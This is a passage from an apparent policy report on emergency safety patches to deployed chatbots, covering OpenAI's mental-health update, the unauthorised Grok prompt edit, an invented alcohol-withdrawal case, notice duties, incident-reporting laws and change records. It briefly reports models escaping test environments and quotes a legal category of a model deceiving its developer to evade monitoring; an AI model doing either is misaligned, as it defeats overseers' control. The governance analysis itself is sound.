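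The repair had taken much longer to prepare than any emergency would allow. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside experts, retrained the model and measured the effect. Over several months, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or gave advice. The main result was a 65% to 80% fall in unsatisfactory replies compared with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

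| Type of conversation | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Acceptable replies in a hard test, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Each method has a weakness. The figures for real use are estimates, because these conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI built the hard tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any new version would have looked better. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced as the default, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the October update. But all three methods showed a substantial improvement, and their different weaknesses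 are unlikely to account for all of it.

A fall of 65% also does not show how many bad replies remain. If 20% of replies had been unsatisfactory before, 7% still would be. OpenAI counted a reply as unsatisfactory if it did not fully follow the company's own guides, which includes much milder problems than encouraging suicide. OpenAI did not count injuries or deaths. The update probably made dangerous replies rarer, but nobody can work out from these figures how many people it protected.

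OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also compares the two versions on other subjects. The new model was safer on most of them, but its score on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a set of short factual questions, its accuracy dropped from 46% to 44% and its rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. A hurried patch could easily cause larger ones, and the developer wouldn't know unless it reran the same tests.

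Developers can also check whether a safeguard has made everyday conversations worse. In 2026 OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

An expiry date helps keep the stopgap from becoming permanent. Once the immediate danger has passed, engineers have other work and may never replace a crude filter that seems to work. Two weeks would be a reasonable first period. At the end of it, the approver should have to renew the patch with reasons, replace it with the repair or remove it. The patch should not switch off automatically, because the fault might still be there. A developer that wants to keep the stopgap for good should test and announce it like any other change.

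### Who should approve a patch?

At about 3:15 am on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and circumvented the company's review process for prompts.

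The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its explanation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The statement did not name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. The incident was the second of its kind in three months. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved edit for an instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

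The person who made the May edit used the same kind of access that an emergency patch requires, though nobody presented the edit as a safety measure. If one engineer can change a live model to protect millions of users without asking anyone, that engineer can also change it to spread propaganda to them.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. And it would have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. Publication helps outsiders to spot a strange edit, but only after it has taken effect. A team on duty should shorten an incident, yet xAI still took 16 hours to switch the bot off in July. Review before the change is the most direct protection. It is also what people are most tempted to skip in an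 emergency.

A company can keep most of that protection by separating the power to stop a model from the power to rewrite its instructions. Any trained member of staff could pause a feature or switch to an already tested version, as a Toyota worker can halt the line. Someone who abused this power could interrupt the service but couldn't give the model new instructions. A second person would have to read any new instructions, and a named approver would have to accept them. With an on-call rota, this need not take more than a few minutes.

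The approver should not be responsible for sales or release dates. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who emailed executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. That dispute was about testing before release, but an approver responsible for a launch would face the same pressure when asked to restrict a popular model.

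Even a well-placed approver works for the company, so someone outside it should review the decision. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that organisations may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Those reports assess the overall risk of its models, so reviewing them is not the same as examining a single emergency patch.

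Staff also need to know which outsiders they may talk to. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to its oversight committees. OpenAI had reportedly accused them of mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that well-defined internal procedures, and the freedom to work with outside experts without fear, are an essential safety mechanism. Whether or not the accusation is true, an engineer who is unsure of the rules may hesitate to show a psychiatrist a worrying transcript. An emergency plan should list the outside experts whom staff can call and state what they may share.

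### An invented case

Suppose a company releases a warmer, more encouraging version of its chatbot. The following week, two doctors at different hospitals each report treating a heavy drinker who had seizures after giving up alcohol overnight. Both patients had told the chatbot about their plan, and it had congratulated them without mentioning that sudden withdrawal can kill a heavy drinker.

Engineers write 200 test conversations in which a heavy drinker plans to stop that night. The new version leaves out the warning in 120 of them, and the previous version in 10. The company could roll back to the previous version, but that would change every conversation to correct one kind of advice. The company already has a classifier that recognises conversations about drinking, so engineers add an instruction, in those conversations only, to tell heavy drinkers to see a doctor before they stop.

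Now suppose the company receives the same letters but tells the chatbot to refuse all questions about alcohol, drugs and medicines. Those conversations are long and expensive, and a product manager has wanted to cut them for months.

| Condition | Narrow patch | Broad patch |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Met: two unconnected reports, and engineers reproduced the fault | Met by the same evidence |
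| Grave harm | Met: withdrawal can be fatal | Met |
| Urgency | Met: some users will stop drinking this week | Met |
| No milder effective step | Met: many users would ignore a general health notice | Failed: a warning within the reply would have worked |
| Narrowest scope | Met: only conversations about drinking change | Failed: people lose help with ordinary prescriptions |
| Minimum testing | Met: missing warnings fall from 120 to 6 in 200, and light drinkers get few needless ones | Failed: nobody tested it |
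| Named approver | Met: the safety lead on call, after a colleague has read the wording | Failed: the product manager acted alone |
| Expiry date | Met: 14 days | Failed: none |
| Independent review | Met: an addiction specialist from outside the company, within a month | Failed: none |

The emergency is the same in both versions, but it doesn't justify the broad patch. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together would get a refusal, and might take them anyway. The broad patch could be more dangerous for heavy drinkers, who would still stop drinking suddenly but could no longer get a warning.

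The narrow patch is also only a partial repair. Warnings are missing in 6 of 200 cases (3%), and the classifier will miss people who never mention alcohol by name. The company has two weeks to retrain the model or explain why it needs longer.

If the only evidence had been an anonymous screenshot, and none of the 200 tests had reproduced the fault, the company would not yet have grounds for an emergency patch. It should still try to get the whole conversation from the person who posted the screenshot and replay it on the live model that night, because 200 tests could easily miss a fault that occurs in 1% of such conversations.

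## Who must be told about a change, and how soon?

Suppose the company in the alcohol example releases its narrow patch tonight, so that its chatbot tells heavy drinkers to see a doctor before they stop drinking. Whom the company must tell, and when, depends mostly on where its users live and what it has promised them. European consumers have the strongest claim to notice. In the United States, new AI laws require developers to report certain disasters to the state, but ordinary users have almost no right to be told that a chatbot has changed.

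### What providers promise their users

The large AI companies offer Europeans different terms from everyone else. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that "materially adversely impact you". The promise appears in a clause about changes to both the service and the terms. OpenAI lists safety as a possible reason for a change but does not exempt safety changes from the notice period. On a literal reading, OpenAI would break the contract if it made a same-day safety patch that left European users materially worse off.

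A patch that saves one person's life can leave users who were never at risk worse off. OpenAI could reply that nobody is worse off when a chatbot stops giving dangerous advice. That would be a good answer for the alcohol patch, since few people would mind an extra sentence about seeing a doctor, but a poor one for a change like Replika's, which took away something people were paying for.

Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) promise 30 days' notice only of harmful changes "to these Terms", so OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves without warning. If it closes a service, it promises advance notice and a refund for prepaid, unused services.

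Anthropic promises its European consumers 30 days' notice, "where feasible", of changes that would materially limit or reduce its services, except in urgent situations such as preventing abuse or dealing with security problems. A subscriber who dislikes a material change can cancel and get a refund for the unused part of a subscription bought on Anthropic's website. In the US and several other countries, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow it to modify the service "at any time without notice to you".

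Google (2024) promised to email European users before any change that would harm their use of a service, describing the change, giving its date and explaining any right to leave. It made an exception for urgent situations "such as preventing abuse or harm", which fits an emergency safety patch better than anything in the other companies' terms. Google revised its European terms in July 2026, but its summary of the revisions lists only one clarified sentence in the section on service changes, so the exception is probably still there.

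| Provider and users | Notice of a harmful change to the service | Exception for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Europe | At least 30 days | None |
| OpenAI, elsewhere | None promised unless a service closes | Not needed |
| Anthropic, Europe | At least 30 days where feasible | Urgent situations, such as preventing abuse |
| Anthropic, US and several other countries | None promised, though it will try to give notice if a service closes | Not needed |
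| Google, Europe | "Reasonable" notice by email | Urgent situations, including preventing harm |

OpenAI would do better to write an exception into its European terms than to keep a promise it would have to break in an emergency. But Google and Anthropic have left a gap in theirs, because neither sets a deadline for telling users about an urgent change it has already made.

OpenAI has a separate agreement for business customers. In the May 2025 version, it promises to email a customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, though the email may come after the update. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' written notice to do so. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded the same right to leave in a copy of the agreement from August 2026.

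The charity that uses a model to sort messages from suicidal people could easily spend all five business days finding out why its software had stopped working. Leaving may also be expensive. Unless a customer leaves "for cause", it immediately owes the rest of any minimum spending it agreed to, and the agreement does not make clear whether an unwelcome safety patch would count as cause.

The business agreement also lets OpenAI suspend a customer without prior notice in a "Security Emergency", which OpenAI defines as risky use of the service by the customer or the customer's own users. This covers cutting off someone who is misusing a model, but not repairing a fault in the model itself. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep such a suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once the customer has dealt with the problem. Customers could reasonably ask for the same promises about patches.

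People who use customised versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, have even less protection. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), either OpenAI or the person who made a GPT can remove it at any time, for any reason, without prior notice, so a user could suddenly lose a companion they had confided in for a year.

### What European consumer law adds

A company's terms can't take away the rights that Europeans have under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019. The directive is still in force, and it can cover free services too, because a consumer who hands over personal data may have the same protection as one who pays. Article 19, which applies to contracts made since January 2022, allows a company to change a continuing digital service if it meets these conditions:

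- The contract permits the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company explains the change clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company explains it reasonably in advance, in a lasting form such as an email. The consumer can then leave free of charge within 30 days of the explanation or the change, whichever comes later.

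Article 19 has no exception for emergencies, but it applies only to changes beyond what is needed to keep the service "in conformity", which roughly means as good and as safe as the contract promises and consumers can reasonably expect. A chatbot that congratulates a heavy drinker on stopping overnight arguably falls below that standard. If so, the narrow patch only restores conformity, and Article 8 applies instead. Article 8 requires a company to supply the updates that keep a service in conformity and to tell consumers about them, but it sets no period of advance notice, so the company could apply the patch tonight.

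The broad patch in the same example made the model refuse every question about alcohol, drugs and medicines, which went well beyond repairing the fault. The company would probably owe its users advance notice of that patch and a chance to leave. The directive therefore gives developers a legal as well as an ethical reason to keep an urgent patch narrow.

A rollback is harder to classify, because it may remove features that users like along with the fault. On the first night, a developer can plausibly argue that nothing else would have made the service safe again. By the third week, engineers may have a safe version that keeps those features, and a user could then argue that leaving them out is no longer part of the repair.

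The directive also doesn't say how many days count as "reasonably in advance". A court might accept very short notice when lives are at risk, but it could hardly accept notice given after the change. A company can normally avoid giving users the right to leave by letting them keep the old version at no extra cost, provided that version still meets the standard. In an emergency it usually can't, because the old version has the fault.

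### An emergency exception for platforms, and a Chinese rule on companions

EU Regulation 2019/1150 includes an explicit emergency exception to its notice rule. The regulation covers online platforms, such as marketplaces and app stores, that connect businesses with consumers. A platform must give its business users at least 15 days' notice before it changes its terms. Article 3 lets it make the change without waiting if it must deal with an "unforeseen and imminent danger" from fraud, malware, spam, data breaches or other cybersecurity risks.

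The exception would seldom help a chatbot developer. It covers changes to a platform's terms, whereas a safety patch changes how a model behaves. The dangers it lists also do not include a model that encourages suicide. But the exception sensibly removes the waiting period while keeping the duty to notify, so a platform in an emergency must still tell its business users what it has changed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws on platforms cover much of the same ground. Google still listed the regulation among the definitions for its European terms in July 2026.

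In December 2025, China's internet regulator issued draft rules for human-like AI services, such as AI companions. A provider that took a human-like feature offline, or lost it to a technical fault, would have to handle the matter properly, for example by telling users in advance or making a public statement. The public statement seems to be the alternative for emergencies, since providers can't announce a breakdown in advance. The draft is about features that disappear, so a company that removed romantic conversation overnight would fall within it, but one that made the same companion a little colder might not.

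### What developers must report to the authorities

Most duties in newer AI laws begin after something has gone wrong, and the developer's report must mainly cover the incident itself. Each law defines "incident" differently.

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, school admissions and the triage of emergency patients. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. It must also inform distributors and, where relevant, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must tell the authorities about the problem and what it has done to correct it. The article does not require the provider to warn anyone before it acts.

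Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Articles 20 and 73 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to delay this until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

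The most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, come under a different part of the Act. Since August 2025 their providers have had to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, sets deadlines for these reports. It counts serious harm to mental health, as well as physical injury, as a serious incident. Signatories must report what they have done or plan to do in response, send updates until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

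California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule sounds as if lawmakers wrote it for a chatbot that is endangering its users, but it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

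- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

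A chatbot that gives lethal advice to one person at a time fits none of these categories well, even if the danger is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the shortest ordinary deadline, 72 hours. It has much the same gap because New York amended it to follow California's law closely.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
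| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally August 2026, with a delay to December 2027 or later |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious security breach; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Underlying duty since August 2025 |
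| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

In the alcohol example, if the company has signed the EU code and its model is powerful enough to be covered, it should report the two patients' seizures to EU authorities within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. That report could be due even if both patients lived in California. The company would probably still have nothing to report in California or New York.

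### Does anyone have to tell users about the patch?

A regulator who knows about the seizures can't warn a man who stopped drinking yesterday on the model's old advice. The company has to notify users for a warning to reach him, and most of these laws don't require it to.

| Rule | Ordinary users | Business customers | Authorities | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Content Directive | Told of the change | – | – | – |
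| AI Act, Article 20 (high-risk systems) | – | Told of the correction | Told of the problem and correction, if there is a risk | – |
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | – | – | Told of the incident | – |
| EU code of practice | – | – | Told of the incident and response | – |
| California's SB 53 | – | – | Told of the incident | Can read a report on each new or substantially modified model |
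| New York's RAISE Act | – | – | Told of the incident | Can read the developer's safety framework |
| OpenAI's business agreement | – | Told if the service is materially reduced | – | – |

Only the Digital Content Directive, which covers digital services in general, clearly gives ordinary users a right to be told about the patch itself. Article 20 of the AI Act comes close, but it protects organisations that use a system in their work and doesn't cover a person who chats with an AI at home.

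SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of one of its largest models. A retrained model could qualify, but an edit to the system prompt almost certainly wouldn't, even though it can change the model's answers to millions of people the same day.

Two states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, and these concern users more directly. Baker McKenzie lists the requirements. In California, operators must tell people that the chatbot isn't human if they might think otherwise, and must publish their protocols for preventing suicide and self-harm. From July 2027 they must also report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. New York requires protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, and periodic reminders that the user is not talking to a person. Neither list includes a duty to announce a change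 in the model.

California's duty to publish could still give users some notice. If a patch changes how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, the published protocol may become out of date, and the operator would then have to revise it. But a revised protocol on a website is weak notice, because users would have to find both versions and compare them to learn what had changed.

Lawmakers could close most of this gap with a short rule. Any developer that changes a live model to reduce a risk to life would have to publish a dated notice the same day and contact people who may have acted on the earlier answers. Car makers already have to notify owners as well as the regulator. The rule would not delay patches and would cost developers little.

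Developers might fairly object to announcing every adjustment, since they adjust their systems constantly and users would soon ignore a stream of notices. But a company that has met the conditions for an emergency patch has already decided that the change is exceptional. If it makes so many emergency patches that users stop reading the notices, the frequency of emergencies is the bigger problem.

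### OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates

In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", but later in the account it said only that it would "try to communicate even subtle changes" that meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. It also promised that announcements of smaller updates would explain known limitations, as those for major launches did.

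OpenAI has since given proper warning of some large changes. It announced o3's retirement in its release notes 90 days ahead, and it gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks' notice in early 2026. Neither case tests the promise much, because a company can't remove a popular model without people noticing.

A better test was OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's answering time in January 2026, which it recorded in its release notes 25 days later. OpenAI could argue that this fell outside its promise to announce model updates, because the model's weights had not changed. But a user who gets a hastier answer can't tell which component is responsible, and OpenAI made the promise after an update had effects that users noticed but the release notes did not explain.

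OpenAI announced its safety router in early September 2025, but users were already arguing about switches partway through a chat when the company explained them in a post on X. Most ChatGPT users would never have seen that post.

Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that OpenAI is more dependable about announcing changes that users would notice anyway. Neither version of the promise includes a deadline, so an entry published 25 days after a change does not clearly break it. OpenAI could easily add "on the day the change takes effect", and outsiders could then check whether it had kept the promise.

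### A model notice

A good notice tells people what changed, why, since when, for whom, until when and how to object. The company in the alcohol example could publish this one as its patch takes effect:

> At 21:40 UTC on 9 March we changed how Assistant 4.2 replies to people who plan to stop drinking. If you drink heavily, it will now tell you to see a doctor before you stop. We made this change without warning because some earlier answers didn't mention that stopping suddenly after heavy drinking can cause seizures and can be fatal. If you have stopped in the past week and feel shaky, sweaty or sick, you should contact a doctor today. If you are confused, see or hear things that aren't there, or have a seizure, you need emergency help. This is true even if the assistant told you that you were doing well. The change applies to everyone who uses the app or website, but it affects only conversations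 about drinking. Your saved conversations are still there. This fix is temporary, and by 23 March we will replace, renew or remove it and tell you here which we have done. If the new answers are unhelpful or wrong, you can choose "Report this change", and a member of staff will read your report and reply within three working days.

The notice gives a version and a date, so the patch would no longer be a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense. It does not explain why the model left out the warning, because the engineers may not know on the first night. The last line lets people object but does not promise to restore the old behaviour.

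Developers who use the model in their own products need different information, and they need it by email:

> Since 21:40 UTC on 9 March, replies from assistant-4.2 about stopping drinking may include one or two extra sentences of medical advice. In our tests, requests for structured data returned the same fields as before. If your product now fails, you can reply to this email and an engineer will contact you within two hours.

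The company should include the sentence about structured data only if its engineers have run those tests. If they haven't, it should tell customers, because customers who know this will run their own.

Release notes are a good permanent record, but few people read them, so the company should also put a short banner in the app. People who discussed giving up alcohol with the faulty version need a direct message as well. If it is sent by email, other people may see the subject line on a shared computer or a locked phone, and "About your drinking" could reveal a secret to a partner or an employer. The subject line should be something more general, such as "A correction to some health answers", and the user can read the details after signing in.

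### What a notice may leave out, and for how long

A developer can leave some details out of the first notice without misleading anyone, if it also decides when to publish them.

| Detail | Reason to wait | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The technical cause | Early explanations are often wrong | When engineers have confirmed it |
| The number of people harmed | Early counts are unreliable | In the fuller account, with the uncertainty explained |
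| A trick for getting round a safeguard | Others could copy it | When it no longer works on any model known to be vulnerable |
| Exact filter words and thresholds | People could write messages that just escape the filter | Possibly never, though an outside reviewer should see them |
| Anything that identifies a patient or victim | Privacy | Only with consent |

California's SB 53 lets a developer black out parts of the safety documents it must publish, for reasons that include public safety and trade secrets. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. A patch notice could follow this precedent and add a review date: "We are not describing how people got round the earlier limit, because the method may still work on other systems. We will review this on 1 April." Readers would then know that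 something was missing and when to ask for it.

The company's lawyers may want to leave out the reason for the patch, in case a plaintiff presents it as an admission. The law partly protects the company from this. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence or a product defect, because judges don't want to discourage repairs. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't cover strict product liability, where a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Many of the claims against OpenAI are product liability claims in California, so its lawyers have reason to be cautious there.

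That caution can affect how the company describes the cause, but the company should still give the warning. It can say "Some earlier answers left out a serious risk" without admitting that those answers injured a particular person. A company that hides a known danger from people who are still exposed to it could face a separate claim for failing to warn them.

### Wording for users in distress

Some people who see a notice will be suicidal, delusional or frightened. No study of Replika or GPT-4o compared wordings, so the advice here is inference, and developers should test it when they make planned changes.

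A banner about the patch should not interrupt someone who is describing a crisis. The patched reply already protects that person, so the notice can wait until they next open the app. The exception is a warning they need immediately. A man who is shaking on his second day without alcohol, for example, must be told at once that he may be in danger, even if the message frightens him.

The notice should make clear that the company did not single anyone out. The company could write, "We have changed how the assistant talks about suicide, for everyone." "We noticed that you have been talking about suicide" could sound like an accusation, and someone with paranoid beliefs might take it as proof that people are watching them. Direct messages are more difficult because they do go to selected people, but the company can honestly explain how it chose them: "We are sending this to everyone who asked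 about stopping a medicine since 1 March." If the fault involves delusions, a general notice to all users may be safer than a targeted one, even though fewer of the people at risk will read it closely.

The notice should also come visibly from the company and not in the chatbot's voice. Some Replika and ChatGPT users already believed that a company had trapped their companion behind its safeguards. A message from the companion saying "I have been changed" would probably strengthen that belief.

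In a notice, plain instructions are more useful than reassurance. A worried person can act on "Don't stop or restart any medicine because of an earlier answer. Ask a doctor or pharmacist first," but not on "Your safety is our top priority." If the subject is self-harm, the notice should leave out any description of a method and include a crisis line that works in the reader's country.

A psychologist can't do much to improve a notice that has to go out in half an hour. Developers should therefore write templates for the most likely faults in advance, including bad advice on medicines, encouragement of self-harm and support for delusions, and ask clinicians and former patients to criticise them. They should have the templates translated at the same time. Posts about losing GPT-4o expressed attachment about twice as often in Japanese as in English, so an English-only notice could miss many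 of the people it would most affect.

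## What records should be kept, and can outsiders check them?

Users need to know what a patch changed, but someone judging months later whether the company was right to make it needs to know much more. A change record is the company's stored account of what it changed, when, who approved the change, on what evidence and with what result. The addiction specialist who reviews the alcohol patch would have to rely mainly on this record, because the company will have taken the faulty version out of service by then.

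### What a change record should contain

A change record should show what the approver knew when they approved the change. After a patch, more letters about the problem may arrive, or doctors may find that a patient's seizures had another cause. If staff add this information to the original entry, the decision can look more or less reasonable than it was. Staff should be able to add dated entries but not alter or delete old ones, and the approver should not control where the records are stored.

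The record also needs the exact wording of the change, because a summary such as "Improved safety on alcohol" would describe both the narrow patch and the one that made the model refuse every question about alcohol, drugs and medicines.

The company might write this entry for its narrow patch. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Letters from doctors at two hospitals, received on 6 and 9 March. Both patients had seizures after the chatbot praised their plan to stop drinking. Engineers reproduced the fault in 120 of 200 test conversations. | Whether the risk was credible when the company acted |
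| Exact change | In conversations that the alcohol classifier flags, we added this instruction: "If the user may drink heavily and plans to stop, warn that stopping suddenly can be fatal and tell them to see a doctor first." | Whether the patch went further than the danger required |
| Versions | Before: assistant-4.2 with prompt 118. After: assistant-4.2 with prompt 119. Same weights and classifier. We saved both versions. | Whether the two versions behave as the company claims |
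| Alternatives | Rollback, which would have changed every conversation. A general health notice, which many users would have ignored. | Whether a milder step would have worked |
| Tests | Missing warnings fell from 120 to 6 in 200. Four of 100 light drinkers got a needless warning. Requests for structured data returned the same fields. | Whether the patch worked, and its side effects |
| Approver | The safety lead on call (full name), after a colleague had read the wording | Whether the approver had the authority and was independent of sales |
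| Affected users | 2,300 people discussed giving up alcohol with the faulty version. The patch applies to everyone. | Whether the company warned the right people |
| Times on 9 March (UTC) | Second letter 13:05, fault reproduced 16:30, approval 21:25, patch live 21:40 | Whether the company acted promptly |
| Notices | Banner and release note 21:40, email to developers 21:55, direct messages 22:30. Report to EU authorities due by 24 March. | Whether each notice went out on time |
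| Expiry | 23 March. We will add the outcome here. | Whether the stopgap became permanent by neglect |

The times may be the most revealing part. After reproducing the fault, the company took almost five hours to write, test and approve one sentence. A reviewer should ask whether that time was spent on careful testing or on waiting for someone to respond.

The entry gives the number of affected users but not their names. Staff need the names to send the direct messages, but they can keep that list separately and delete it sooner. A company could publish most of the rest of the entry. If it publishes only the prompts, as xAI does, outsiders can read the new wording but not the evidence or tests behind it.

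### Patching without destroying the evidence

An urgent patch can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the company overwrites the faulty prompt, nobody can replay the two patients' conversations to find out why the chatbot left out the warning.

The EU's AI Act addresses this problem for serious incidents with high-risk systems. Under paragraph 6 of the current text (European Commission, *Article 73*), a provider that has reported an incident must investigate it without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider may not carry out "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

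Read literally, this restricts investigations, so a provider might argue that it doesn't apply to a repair. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is broader and counts any change that could harm the assessment as an alteration. Its examples include software updates and configuration changes to the parts involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. An emergency edit to a system prompt would easily qualify. But the guidance is a draft, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers the amendments of July 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet published a final version.

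Even on the broader view, the rule doesn't have to delay a patch. The provider must inform the authorities first, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission, and Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report. A company could send a short initial report at 21:35 and apply the patch at 21:40.

The rule will not cover most chatbots, because they are not normally high-risk. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must "keep track of, document, and report" information about serious incidents. That duty requires records, but it does not explicitly require keeping a copy of the faulty version.

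A developer can keep one anyway without losing much time:

1. Staff copy everything that shaped the faulty answers, including the system prompt, the classifier, the routing rules and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They also note which weights the model was using.
2. They calculate a hash of each file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Changing a single letter in the file gives a different hash, so a reviewer can check later that nobody has altered the copy.
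3. They exempt the logs of the relevant conversations from routine deletion.
4. They apply the patch as a new version and leave the old one intact.
5. They keep the old version available on a private system, where investigators can use it but the public can't.

For a prompt edit, the first four steps should take minutes, because the prompt is only text and the weights are already in storage. Running an old version of a large model is expensive, but the company only needs to do so when an investigator asks.

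Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available to customers. Anyone who noted the hash when they tested a model can later confirm that they are using the same files. No other company in the researchers' sample offered this.

With a saved version, engineers can also test their explanations. OpenAI first publicly attributed GPT-4o's flattery to an instruction that turned out not to be the cause. Engineers can check such an explanation by removing the suspected instruction from the old prompt and replaying each bad conversation several times, because the answers vary.

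Customers need their own records. Chishti and colleagues recommend logging the model's identifier and the time with every test. In their trial they used Claude's web interface, which showed a model name but no fixed version, so they could not tell whether an update had caused the database function's overnight failure.

Illinois will require large developers to keep unredacted versions of certain safety documents for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Five years would also be a sensible minimum for change records, since a lawsuit can begin long after the conversation it concerns.

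### What developers publish now

Outsiders who want to check a patch today have much less to work from than a change record. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard that rated nine AI developers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can choose a version that will not change and whether release notes describe changes in behaviour. They also rated seven companies that host other developers' models on four further questions.

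The nine developers averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI got the most, with 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Notes on how an existing model's behaviour has changed | 3 or 4 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A way to match the model now being served to its published safety evaluation | 0 |
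| A usage policy tied to a particular version of the model | 0 |

Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" for notes on changed behaviour, but give the score as 3/9 in the brackets that follow. On either figure, most developers announce new models more reliably than they explain changes to existing ones.

Developers evidently test their models, and some publish the results at length, but outsiders can't tell which version those results describe. OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for systems it calls gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, but does not specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. If OpenAI had patched the model around that time, an outsider could not have told whether the scores described it before or after the patch.

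Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. It states that it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Customers still cannot check whether the snapshot they are using is the one the company tested.

Abraham and Bucknall had one person do all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. This should have caught clear mistakes, but a second person scoring independently might have judged borderline cases differently. They also counted only what outsiders can see, so excellent private records would not raise a developer's score. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples before recording a zero.

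### Three triggers for disclosure

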